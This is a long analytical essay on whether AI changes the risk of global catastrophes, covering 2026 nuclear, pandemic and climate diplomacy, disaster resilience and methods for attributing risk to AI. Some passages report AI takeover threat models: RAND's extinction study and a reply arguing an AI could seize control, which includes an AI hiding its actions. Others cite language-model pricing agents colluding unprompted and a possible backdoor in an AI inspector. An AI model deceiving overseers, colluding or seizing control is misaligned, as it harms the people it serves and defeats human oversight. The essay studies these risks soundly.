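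There is better evidence that AI can help monitor treaties. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a worldwide network of sensors, and software separates the signals of possible explosions from those of earthquakes and noise. Arora, Russell and Sudderth built a replacement for this software, NET-VISA, based on a probabilistic model of how seismic waves travel and how stations detect them. They reported in 2013 that it missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software then in use.

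The test ban has still not come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Monitoring has not settled every dispute either. American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

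Even perfect monitoring deters cheating only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Suppose a government gains 1 from cheating and loses 2 if caught. Monitoring then has to catch more than half of all cheating to make the government worse off for trying. If other states are willing to impose a penalty of only 0.5, the government gains from cheating even when detection is certain.

Secrecy hinders warhead inspections, as it has hindered checks on biological weapons. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way around this. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors, which the host country has secretly preloaded with counts. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another, the host preloads 700 and 300, and both finish at 1,000. A fake produces uneven readings.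 The inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use on the suspect item and which on a warhead known to be real, so a host that preloads false counts risks being caught. The inspectors learn whether the two items match, but nothing about the warhead's design.

This method needs no AI, but AI might extend the idea to things that neutrons can't test, such as a vaccine company's records. A model could read all the records, report only whether the company had complied, and then be deleted. Each government would first have to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door in the model, and researchers still have no reliable way to rule one out. No government has yet accepted an AI inspector of this kind.

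### How AI could make agreement harder

An AI race could raise tensions and divert attention from other dangers, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest in their graph. It could also make governments guard their data more closely. In 2024, President Biden ordered limits on the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to rival states, partly on the grounds that large datasets could help those states develop AI. The rules cover human genetic data, which medical researchers had often shared across borders.

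Fast changes in power are a more serious threat to agreements. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each expects 40 from a war, so both prefer to split it equally. Now suppose AI will soon raise one state's chance of winning to 90 per cent. The other would then expect nothing from a war, and its rival could demand almost everything. The weakening state may prefer to fight now, while it still expects 40 from a war. If its rival's chance were rising only to 55 per cent, waiting would reduce that expected value by 5, which is too little to justify a war.

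*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining can break down when a shift in power is too large for the savings from avoiding war to offset. The threats to sabotage a rival's AI project rest on the same reasoning.

AI tools for cooperation could also help some states at the expense of others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on language models quickly settled on high prices in a simulated market, although nobody had told them to collude. A few powerful states could use similar tools to agree on terms and impose them on everyone else.

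A badly designed agreement that enforces itself would be hard to correct. Even ordinary treaties are hard to correct. The 1992 UN climate convention sorted countries into groups by their position at the time, and governments still argue over that list when they decide who should pay.

### What happened to nuclear limits?

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion. China met the United States once for arms control talks, in November 2023, and then let the talks lapse in protest at American arms transfers to Taiwan.

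Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set no limits on arsenals. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has somewhat over 600 warheads, while the other two are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000.

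There were some hopeful signs. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. Xi's published statement also left out China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first, though China may not have dropped it.

China's build-up of missiles and warheads resembles the problem of shifting power, in which a state that expects to be stronger in ten years has a reason to delay accepting limits. The new weapons are enough to explain this shift without AI.

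### What happened to the pandemic agreement?

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for access to the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half as a donation.

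Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile account from the Canadian outlet Rebel News. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

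According to Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO*), the disputes concern which pathogens the system should cover and how it should treat laboratories and sequence databases. AI could make the database dispute harder to settle, since biological design tools use genetic sequences as raw material and countries may ask for more in return for sharing them. But the basic disagreement long predates those tools. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from WHO because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members didn't agree on a sharing system until 2011, and it covered only influenza.

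The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine developers, says that its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. Better AI tools for drafting WHO agreements would not have led it to rejoin.

### What happened at the climate talks?

COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late, on 22 November 2026, without its main political agreement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear commitments on fossil fuels and climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

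Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the Antalya pact at COP31. According to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the move away from fossil fuels, and many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. Sources in the Turkish presidency similarly said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The EU said that the text weakened earlier commitments.

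These were conflicts of interest that everyone understood, so better information about one another's positions might not have resolved them. Countries did agree on 36 narrower items, and around 80 signed up to a goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035.

AI was mainly a topic of discussion at the COP31 summit. Turkey launched a voluntary pledge to reduce AI's environmental footprint and use AI for green development. The Straits Times' *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31* reports that the pledge had 80 endorsements, though the Turkish minister did not say how many came from countries and how many from companies.

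### What happened to the US-China AI dialogue?

AI has led directly to one new agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

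Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue between the US and China. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The leaders kept to the November date, but they announced only a principle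 and published no procedure for testing models or handling incidents.

US-China competition continued even as Trump and Xi met. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. At the same APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

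An incident channel could still be valuable in a nuclear or biological crisis, for example if one government needed to explain that an attack on the other's network came from a runaway AI agent. But it would work only if the other government answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Can any change be traced to AI?

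The failures of cooperation are easier to explain without AI, because arms control, pathogen sharing and climate talks were all in trouble before capable language models existed, for much the same reasons as today. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the Copenhagen climate summit failed to adopt an agreement in 2009.

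The largest loss of cooperation since 2022 has been in arms control between the United States and Russia, which is not a serious competitor at the frontier of AI. If competition over AI were the main cause of the decline in cooperation, the damage should be worst between the two leading AI powers. The war in Ukraine complicates the comparison, but the US-Russian case does show that cooperation can collapse without an AI race.

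Some effects are explicitly tied to AI. American chip restrictions target China's AI capabilities, and Biden cited AI as one reason for his data order. Wider rivalry also contributed to these measures. Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, so the United States would probably limit some technology exports to China even without AI. But AI has made the restrictions broader and more important to both sides.

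The claim that AI distracts diplomats has less support. The Shenzhen summit covered AI, but it also brought the three largest nuclear powers together to talk about nuclear risk, and trade and Taiwan took up much of the leaders' time. Nobody has shown that time spent on AI would otherwise have gone to arms control.

Evidence that AI helps is just as thin. No major treaty has yet come about because of an AI mediator, forecaster or inspector, and the best experiments involved citizens and games rather than real negotiations between states. The clearest change AI has brought about is the US-China dialogue, which is mostly about dangers from AI itself. As of late 2026, no effect of AI on cooperation over nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change is large enough to distinguish from the effects of existing rivalries.

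## Can AI change how bad a catastrophe is?

AI can affect how bad a catastrophe is even when it doesn't affect whether the catastrophe happens. It could save lives or help survivors rebuild, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, using AI to cut the deaths in a famine from three billion to two billion would save a billion lives, but it might barely change existential risk if humanity would have recovered either way. Using AI to preserve seeds and engineering knowledge for the last few million people would save far fewer lives, but it could determine whether they rebuilt.

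The existential risk from a hazard is the chance that it causes a global catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe then becomes existential. Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If a supervolcano erupts about once in 10,000 years, the chance of an eruption in a given century is about 1 per cent. Even if all of the natural risk Ord estimated came from such eruptions, only about one in a hundred of them would be existential. If AI halved that share, it would halve the existential risk from supervolcanoes, although eruptions would be just as frequent.

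### Eruptions and impacts

Nobody knows how to prevent a large volcanic eruption. AI might help volcanologists interpret earthquakes, gas and ground movement, but a warning saves people only if officials act on it. In 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed about 23,000 people, although scientists had already mapped the areas at risk. In 1991, without AI, officials moved tens of thousands of people away from Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines before it erupted, and probably saved thousands of lives.

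The largest volcanic eruptions could kill most of their victims far away, because sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere block sunlight and ruin harvests. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in April 1815. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, the "volcanic winter" that followed brought frosts to the United States in June and August and to China in July, and reduced harvests led to famines in several parts of the world. The American frosts came in 1816, more than a year after the eruption. A government that had understood what the particles would do could have used that year to store grain and plant hardier crops. Better forecasts of an eruption's effects could therefore reduce deaths even if nobody predicted the eruption itself.

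An asteroid impact is different because people may be able to prevent it. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of them is on course to hit Earth in the next century. They have found perhaps half of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. AI can help find asteroids by picking out faint moving objects in telescope images, and it could help engineers plan a mission to push one off course.

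The ability to deflect asteroids is also dangerous, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described this danger in a 1994 *Nature* article, *Dangers of asteroid deflection*. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second ten years ahead moves it by about 6,300 kilometres, roughly the radius of the Earth, which can turn a hit into a miss or a near miss into a hit.

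Large asteroid impacts are so rare that even a tiny chance of someone misusing deflection technology matters. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024), Rivers, Hinge and colleagues cite odds of about one in a million a year for a large impact. A perfect deflection system would remove that risk, but it would do more harm than good if the yearly chance of someone using it to cause such an impact were higher than that. Misuse seems very unlikely, because the asteroid would take years to arrive, other countries' telescopes might see it coming, and a state that wanted to destroy an enemy already has missiles that arrive in half an hour. The remaining danger comes from a leader or group that wants to kill everyone.

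Governments can avoid most of this danger by searching for asteroids now and building a deflector only if they find an asteroid on course to hit Earth. AI could make that strategy safer if it shortened the time needed to design a mission. But it would also shorten the time an attacker needed, and a catalogue of near misses would help the attacker choose an asteroid to divert towards Earth.

### Ten years of failed harvests

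Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars can all block sunlight, so preparing for one helps with the others. Nuclear war is probably the main reason to prepare. Rivers and colleagues cite odds of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war and 0.01 per cent for a supervolcano, though the nuclear estimate is much more uncertain. At those odds, nuclear war would be more likely than a supervolcano to darken the sky even if only one nuclear war in 50 burned enough cities to do it.

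Rivers and colleagues, most of whom work for ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, modelled a war in which Russia and the United States explode 4,400 warheads over cities and the fires send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, croplands are on average 16°C colder, with 85 per cent less sunlight and 68 per cent less rain. The effects can last 10 to 15 years, longer than those of a comparable eruption, because the soot rises higher. Researchers dispute how much soot burning cities would send that high, and Rivers and colleagues treat this amount as the worst plausible case.

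An earlier study by Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that crop production would fall by 89 per cent and three-quarters of humanity would starve. It assumed that food trade would stop and people would adapt only a little. Rivers and colleagues changed those assumptions one at a time. Their model calculates how each country could best use its food, month by month, for ten years. The results are the share of people who could receive 2,100 calories a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing.

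| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; most feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also large-scale production of resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

With no trade and no adaptation, only 15 per cent of the world's people could be fed. All the adaptation measures together, without trade, could feed another 53 per cent, or about 4 billion people. Restoring trade could feed the remaining 2.5 billion.

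Resilient foods, which depend less on a normal climate, include potatoes, sugar beet and other cool-tolerant crops grown in the tropics, seaweed, sugar from converted paper mills, crops in simple plastic greenhouses, and edible bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that growing such bacteria is one of the most scalable ways to feed the United States without farms. With some warning, feeding the whole country on industrial food "seems feasible", though people would need other foods or supplements for complete nutrition.

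Rivers and colleagues expect their figures to be an upper bound on how many people would survive the famine, because the figures leave out deaths from the explosions, continued fighting, hoarding, economic collapse and damage to infrastructure.

### What could AI add?

The model uses linear optimisation, a standard mathematical method from the 1940s, and needs no AI. AI could make such plans more useful, for example by estimating food stocks where records are poor or by turning a national plan into instructions for each district. It may be less useful for forecasting the weather, because models such as GenCast learn from the weather of recent decades, which includes nothing like a 16°C fall in temperature. Models built on physical laws would probably be more reliable.

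Even with AI, changing crops would take months. Rivers and colleagues assume two months before farmers start planting different crops and another eight before the change affects the food supply. If AI cut the two months of planning to two weeks, the total delay would fall from ten months to about eight and a half. In the coldest year, moving crops would raise yields from 11 per cent of normal to 17 per cent, but farmers might not achieve that gain with crops they had never grown. An AI adviser on their phones could help them choose planting dates and recognise diseases, provided they could get the seeds and fertiliser.

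Physical production limits the other foods even more. To build seaweed farms fast enough, factories would have to make 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times as much as in 2016. AI might design a better rope machine or find factories that could switch to making rope, but workers would still have to convert the factories. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, roughly the area of Mexico.

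AI could probably help most before the disaster. Rivers and colleagues think that $30 million to $300 million of research and pilot projects would make a reasonably successful scale-up possible. Some of this work suits automation. For example, *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* reports a trial of automated toxin screening on a concentrate made from red maple leaves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that balanced diets of resilient foods look technically achievable, although some vitamins or minerals could run short. AI could help search for safe foods, improve strains of bacteria and look for missing nutrients, and once scientists have printed a safe recipe, people can use it without a computer.

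Rationing depends more on politics. Governments would have to save food for the coldest years while people were already hungry. Machine learning could help identify who needs help, as it did in Togo, but Britain rationed food with paper books in the Second World War, and the diets of its poorest people improved. Trade depends on politics too. Countries banned food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, in crises far milder than a nuclear winter. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that many countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. A forecast that everyone could eat if trade continued might persuade some exporters to keep selling, but a government facing riots may not trust it.

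### What fails if the power goes out?

Most of these uses assume that AI still works. A data centre needs electricity, cooling, network connections and people to maintain it. A 100-megawatt centre running on diesel generators would burn more than 600,000 litres a day, and farmers and food lorries would also need that fuel. Operators usually replace servers after about five years, but the soot could stay in the atmosphere for 10 to 15 years. Only a few places have factories that can make advanced chips.

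Nuclear war could destroy much of this at once. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, argue that a war between major powers could cause industry to collapse worldwide as supply chains failed, making it harder to adapt to nuclear winter. Countries that were not bombed could then still lose access to AI. A farmer in Brazil, for example, would get little help from a cloud service whose computers are mostly in the warring countries.

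Other disasters could cut the power without darkening the sky. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, list solar storms, nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, pandemics and cyberattacks as possible causes of severe grid damage. A loss of power would stop most factories, including those that make fertiliser and pesticides, so harvests would fall even in good weather. Jehn and colleagues expect this to disrupt food trade less than a loss of sunlight would. But a loss of power could affect AI more than a loss of sunlight, because even undamaged computers might be unusable.

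Some AI could survive a catastrophe, because small models can run on a laptop without an internet connection. In good sunlight, a 400-watt solar panel produces about 1,600 watt-hours a day. With 85 per cent less sunlight it would still produce about 240, enough to run a 50-watt laptop for almost five hours. A hospital or farming cooperative could store a small model along with technical manuals. But small models make more mistakes than the best ones, and a wrong answer about which plants are safe to eat could kill people. Nobody has shown that such a model improves survival in a disaster.

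Relying on AI in normal times could also make a disaster worse. If AI runs the warehouses and power grids, and the staff who once ran them by hand have left, a disaster that disables the AI also cuts off those services. Suppose AI cuts deaths by 30 per cent when it works, but deaths rise by 40 per cent when it fails because people can no longer use the old methods. If AI has an even chance of working after the disaster, expected deaths rise by 5 per cent.

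In general, AI reduces expected deaths only if

w × b > (1 − w) × d

where w is the chance that AI keeps working, b is the share of deaths it prevents when it works, and d is the proportional rise in deaths when it fails. The chance w is probably high in a local flood and much lower in a world war. AI could therefore save lives in most disasters and still make the worst ones deadlier. Companies and governments can reduce d by keeping paper records, training people to work without software and practising for its loss.

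### The International AI Safety Report's evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chapter on societal resilience, mostly about resilience to harm caused by AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report also claims that AI can strengthen resilience by making disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate. It predicts that AI will help detect biological threats, develop treatments and support public administration when officials are overwhelmed.

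The chapter offers little evidence for the broadest of these claims. The passage on disaster management is one sentence with two references, and the passages on institutions mostly describe what AI could do. One of the more concrete examples is Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025. The chapter describes current efforts to build resilience to AI's harms as uneven and largely untested, and it doesn't claim to have shown that AI would reduce deaths in a global catastrophe.

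The evidence that AI can help is better for narrower tasks such as weather forecasts and flood alerts, but a good forecast alone doesn't keep a whole society working. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed disrupted because roads and railways were still delayed and airline staff couldn't get to work.

### RAND's study of extinction

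RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether any of these catastrophes could kill everyone. It considers an AI system that tries to cause extinction, but its estimates of what weapons, pathogens and gases can do would apply equally to a human attacker.

Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human. They asked only whether such an attempt could succeed, not how likely AI was to try.

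| Hazard | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | People live too far apart, and the warheads can't irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Possibly | Isolated communities would survive unless the attacker reached them too |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes in secret |

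The RAND team concluded that even using all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, since the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Ordinary carbon dioxide would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team accepted that this scenario might disprove its hypothesis, but wrote that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about.

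Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that everyone catches the disease, since people would hide from it. But it understates the difficulty of recovery, because the survivors would be scattered. A city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one, so many might never find each other or keep anything working.

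The Sociable quotes the team's warning that a shrunken population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". The team also thought an attacker could combine methods, for example by releasing a pathogen and then using nuclear weapons against the surviving communities.

Vermeer lists four things AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without humans. A speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025) relies on the last of these, arguing that if civilisation collapsed, AI that still needed human power stations would stop working and some people would survive. That dependence would also deprive the survivors of any helpful AI.

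### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had no reason to assume an AI much cleverer than its researchers would use only three methods. Its main objection was that an attacker doesn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

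The objection is right that RAND's threshold is much higher than the one for losing control. The Dutch example is weaker than the percentage suggests, because a German army had already invaded and many soldiers had died fighting it. The Netherlands also regained its freedom in 1945 with help from abroad, whereas victims of a worldwide takeover would have nobody to help them. A reader of the reply complained that it named no specific method that RAND had missed. That is fair, but it doesn't justify RAND's approach, because failing to think of a fourth method doesn't show that none exists.

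The two sides are partly answering different questions. RAND chose to study extinction rather than collapse, so its finding that nuclear war would leave survivors is weak evidence on whether the war would be existential in Ord's sense. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* suggests that the greatest existential danger from nuclear war may be a collapse of civilisation that changes humanity's course for the worse, but says nobody knows how likely that is. Survivors might never rebuild industry, or they might rebuild under a regime that nobody could remove.

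AI could affect both whether society recovers and how it is governed afterwards. Offline models and printed plans might help a few million survivors relearn how to make fertiliser or repair a generator. But a government that used AI surveillance to enforce rationing might keep the surveillance after the food shortage ended. Counting survivors would not reveal this danger, because the rationing could save many lives.

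## How much of a change in risk can be attributed to AI?

The simplest measure of AI's effect is the probability of a catastrophe with AI minus the probability without it, over the same period. If a severe pandemic has a 3 per cent chance in the coming decade and would have a 2 per cent chance in the same world without AI, AI adds 1 percentage point. Only one of these worlds will exist, so nobody can observe the difference directly. Analysts also have to decide what "without AI" means, and how to divide responsibility when AI does harm only in combination with something else.

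### Choosing a baseline

The amount of a change in risk attributed to AI can change completely with the counterfactual baseline, which is the world used for comparison. The table gives invented probabilities of a severe pandemic in a decade.

| World | Probability | Effect of AI, measured against this world |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops as expected | 2.4% | |
| No AI | 2.6% | −0.2 points |
| AI frozen at today's level | 2.0% | +0.4 points |
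| Slower AI | 2.2% | +0.2 points |

In this example, today's AI lowers the risk by helping health agencies, and later models raise it by helping attackers. The resulting risk is lower than if AI had never been invented, but higher than if AI progress stopped now.

The no-AI baseline measures the technology's overall effect, which matters more to historians than to governments because nobody can undo its invention. A world without AI is also hard to imagine in detail, because people would have spent the money and talent on something else. The frozen baseline suits decisions about whether to train stronger models, although the comparison world would still change as more people learned to use existing models. The slower-AI baseline suits decisions about a pause or a licensing rule, but estimates based on it have to include the extra years of exposure to dangers that AI might have reduced.

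Health researchers also have to choose a baseline when they estimate how much disease a risk factor causes. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) compares people's present exposure with the level that carries the least risk, which is zero for smoking but about 120 mmHg for systolic blood pressure. AI may be more like blood pressure, since a world with none of it may not be the safest, but nobody knows what the safest level is. The baseline can also be closer to present exposure. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, uses a formula that can compare current smoking with any alternative level. For AI, a similar comparison might be with slower development instead of no AI at all.

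### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists often express the difference as a share of the total. The attributable fraction is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

where R₁ is the risk in the actual population and R₀ is the risk in the comparison population. In the opening example it is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. The related idea of attributable risk, which is the plain difference between two rates, goes back to Levin's work on cancer in 1953, according to *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*.

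AI could account for a large share of a risk and still add little danger if the total risk is small. For example, half of a one-in-a-million risk is far less than a hundredth of a 3 per cent risk.

Attributable fractions overlap, as Ord's risk factors do. Plass and colleagues list the shares of heart disease in the European Union in 2019 that researchers attributed to 11 groups of risk factors. Diet and high blood pressure each account for 56 per cent and cholesterol for 48 per cent, and the 11 shares add up to 269 per cent. Many patients would have stayed healthy if any one of several factors had been different, so they are counted under each of those factors. Plass and colleagues combine the fractions by multiplying the shares that would remain after removing each factor, then subtracting the result from 1. For heart disease this gives about 97 per cent. The formula assumes that the factors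 act independently, and it doesn't show how much of the 97 per cent is due to each factor.

AI's effect on risk is easy to double count because AI acts through other risk factors. Ord's guess that great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk this century already includes some of the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If AI made such a war a tenth more likely, it might add about 0.17 points. An analyst who listed those 0.17 points under war, then added AI's whole effect on nuclear risk, would count some of the same wars twice. It is safer to assign each catastrophe to a single hazard, add up the risks, and compare the totals with and without AI.

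### An example with two causes

In a hypothetical example, the probability of an engineered pandemic in a given decade depends on whether AI helps attackers and whether DNA suppliers screen their orders properly.

| | Strict screening | Lax screening |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1% | 2% |
| AI help | 2% | 6% |

In the most dangerous case, removing the AI help lowers the risk from 6 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 4 percentage points. Tightening the screening instead also lowers it by 4 points. The two reductions sum to 8 points, but the risk in the most dangerous case is only 5 points higher than in the safest case. The sum is larger because it counts twice the danger that the two causes create together.

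| Method | AI | Lax screening | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one cause to the safest case | 1 | 1 | 2 | How much harm does this cause do alone? |
| Remove one cause from the worst case | 4 | 4 | 8 | How much would fixing only this save? |
| Add the causes in order, AI first | 1 | 4 | 5 | How much did each add when it arrived? |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | What is an even-handed split of the excess? |

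The Shapley value averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could arrive. AI adds 1 point if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. The causes' shares always add up to the total excess. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) endorses the method for dividing up investment returns and notes that no other method meets the same four conditions. Climate scientists separate the influences in their models with a method that *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves is equivalent.

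An even-handed split of the risk is a poor guide to what a government should do. The split credits tighter screening with a reduction of 2.5 points, but tightening it lowers the risk by 4 points if AI help is already available and by only 1 if AI companies have already blocked that help.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose screening consists of a sequence check and a customer check, and is lax only if suppliers skip both. Treating the two checks as separate causes lowers AI's Shapley value from 2.5 to 2 points and gives each check 1.5 points, even though the risk itself is unchanged. A longer list also requires many more estimates, because each added cause doubles the number of combinations, which reaches 1,024 with ten causes.

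### Responsibility after the event

Data on smoking and asbestos show the same pattern. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer incidence rates of 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both. For someone exposed to both, removing smoking would reduce the risk by 85 per cent, and removing asbestos would reduce it by 79 per cent.

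Luo and colleagues ask how to divide responsibility when a worker exposed to both smoking and asbestos has developed cancer. They consider each way the cancer could have arisen and split responsibility equally wherever both exposures contributed. This assigns about 52 per cent to smoking, 46 per cent to asbestos and 3 per cent to the worker's background risk. For the invented pandemic, their formula assigns 42 per cent each to AI and lax screening, and 17 per cent to background risk.

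A court might judge AI's contribution differently. A common legal test asks whether an exposure at least doubled the risk. AI help passes that test here when screening is lax, because it triples the risk. But in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), which Luo and colleagues discuss, asbestos at a workplace had raised the risk of disease by only about 18%. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had "materially increased the risk". An AI company's liability for an attack is therefore a separate question from how much risk its model added.

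### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The closest attempt to quantify AI's contribution to a catastrophe is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change in 13 scenarios about the abilities of language models and under various safeguards.

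| Situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition attached | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The 0.4 per cent figure applies to the 1.25 per cent scenario, not the virology test. In that scenario, the safeguards bring the risk almost back to its starting point. But the fall of 0.85 points doesn't measure AI's contribution, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI.

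Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

The 0.3 per cent is the experts' forecast for the world they expected, including some chance that AI would pass the test. Subtracting it from 1.5 per cent therefore doesn't show that AI adds 1.2 points a year, because that would require a forecast for a world without AI.

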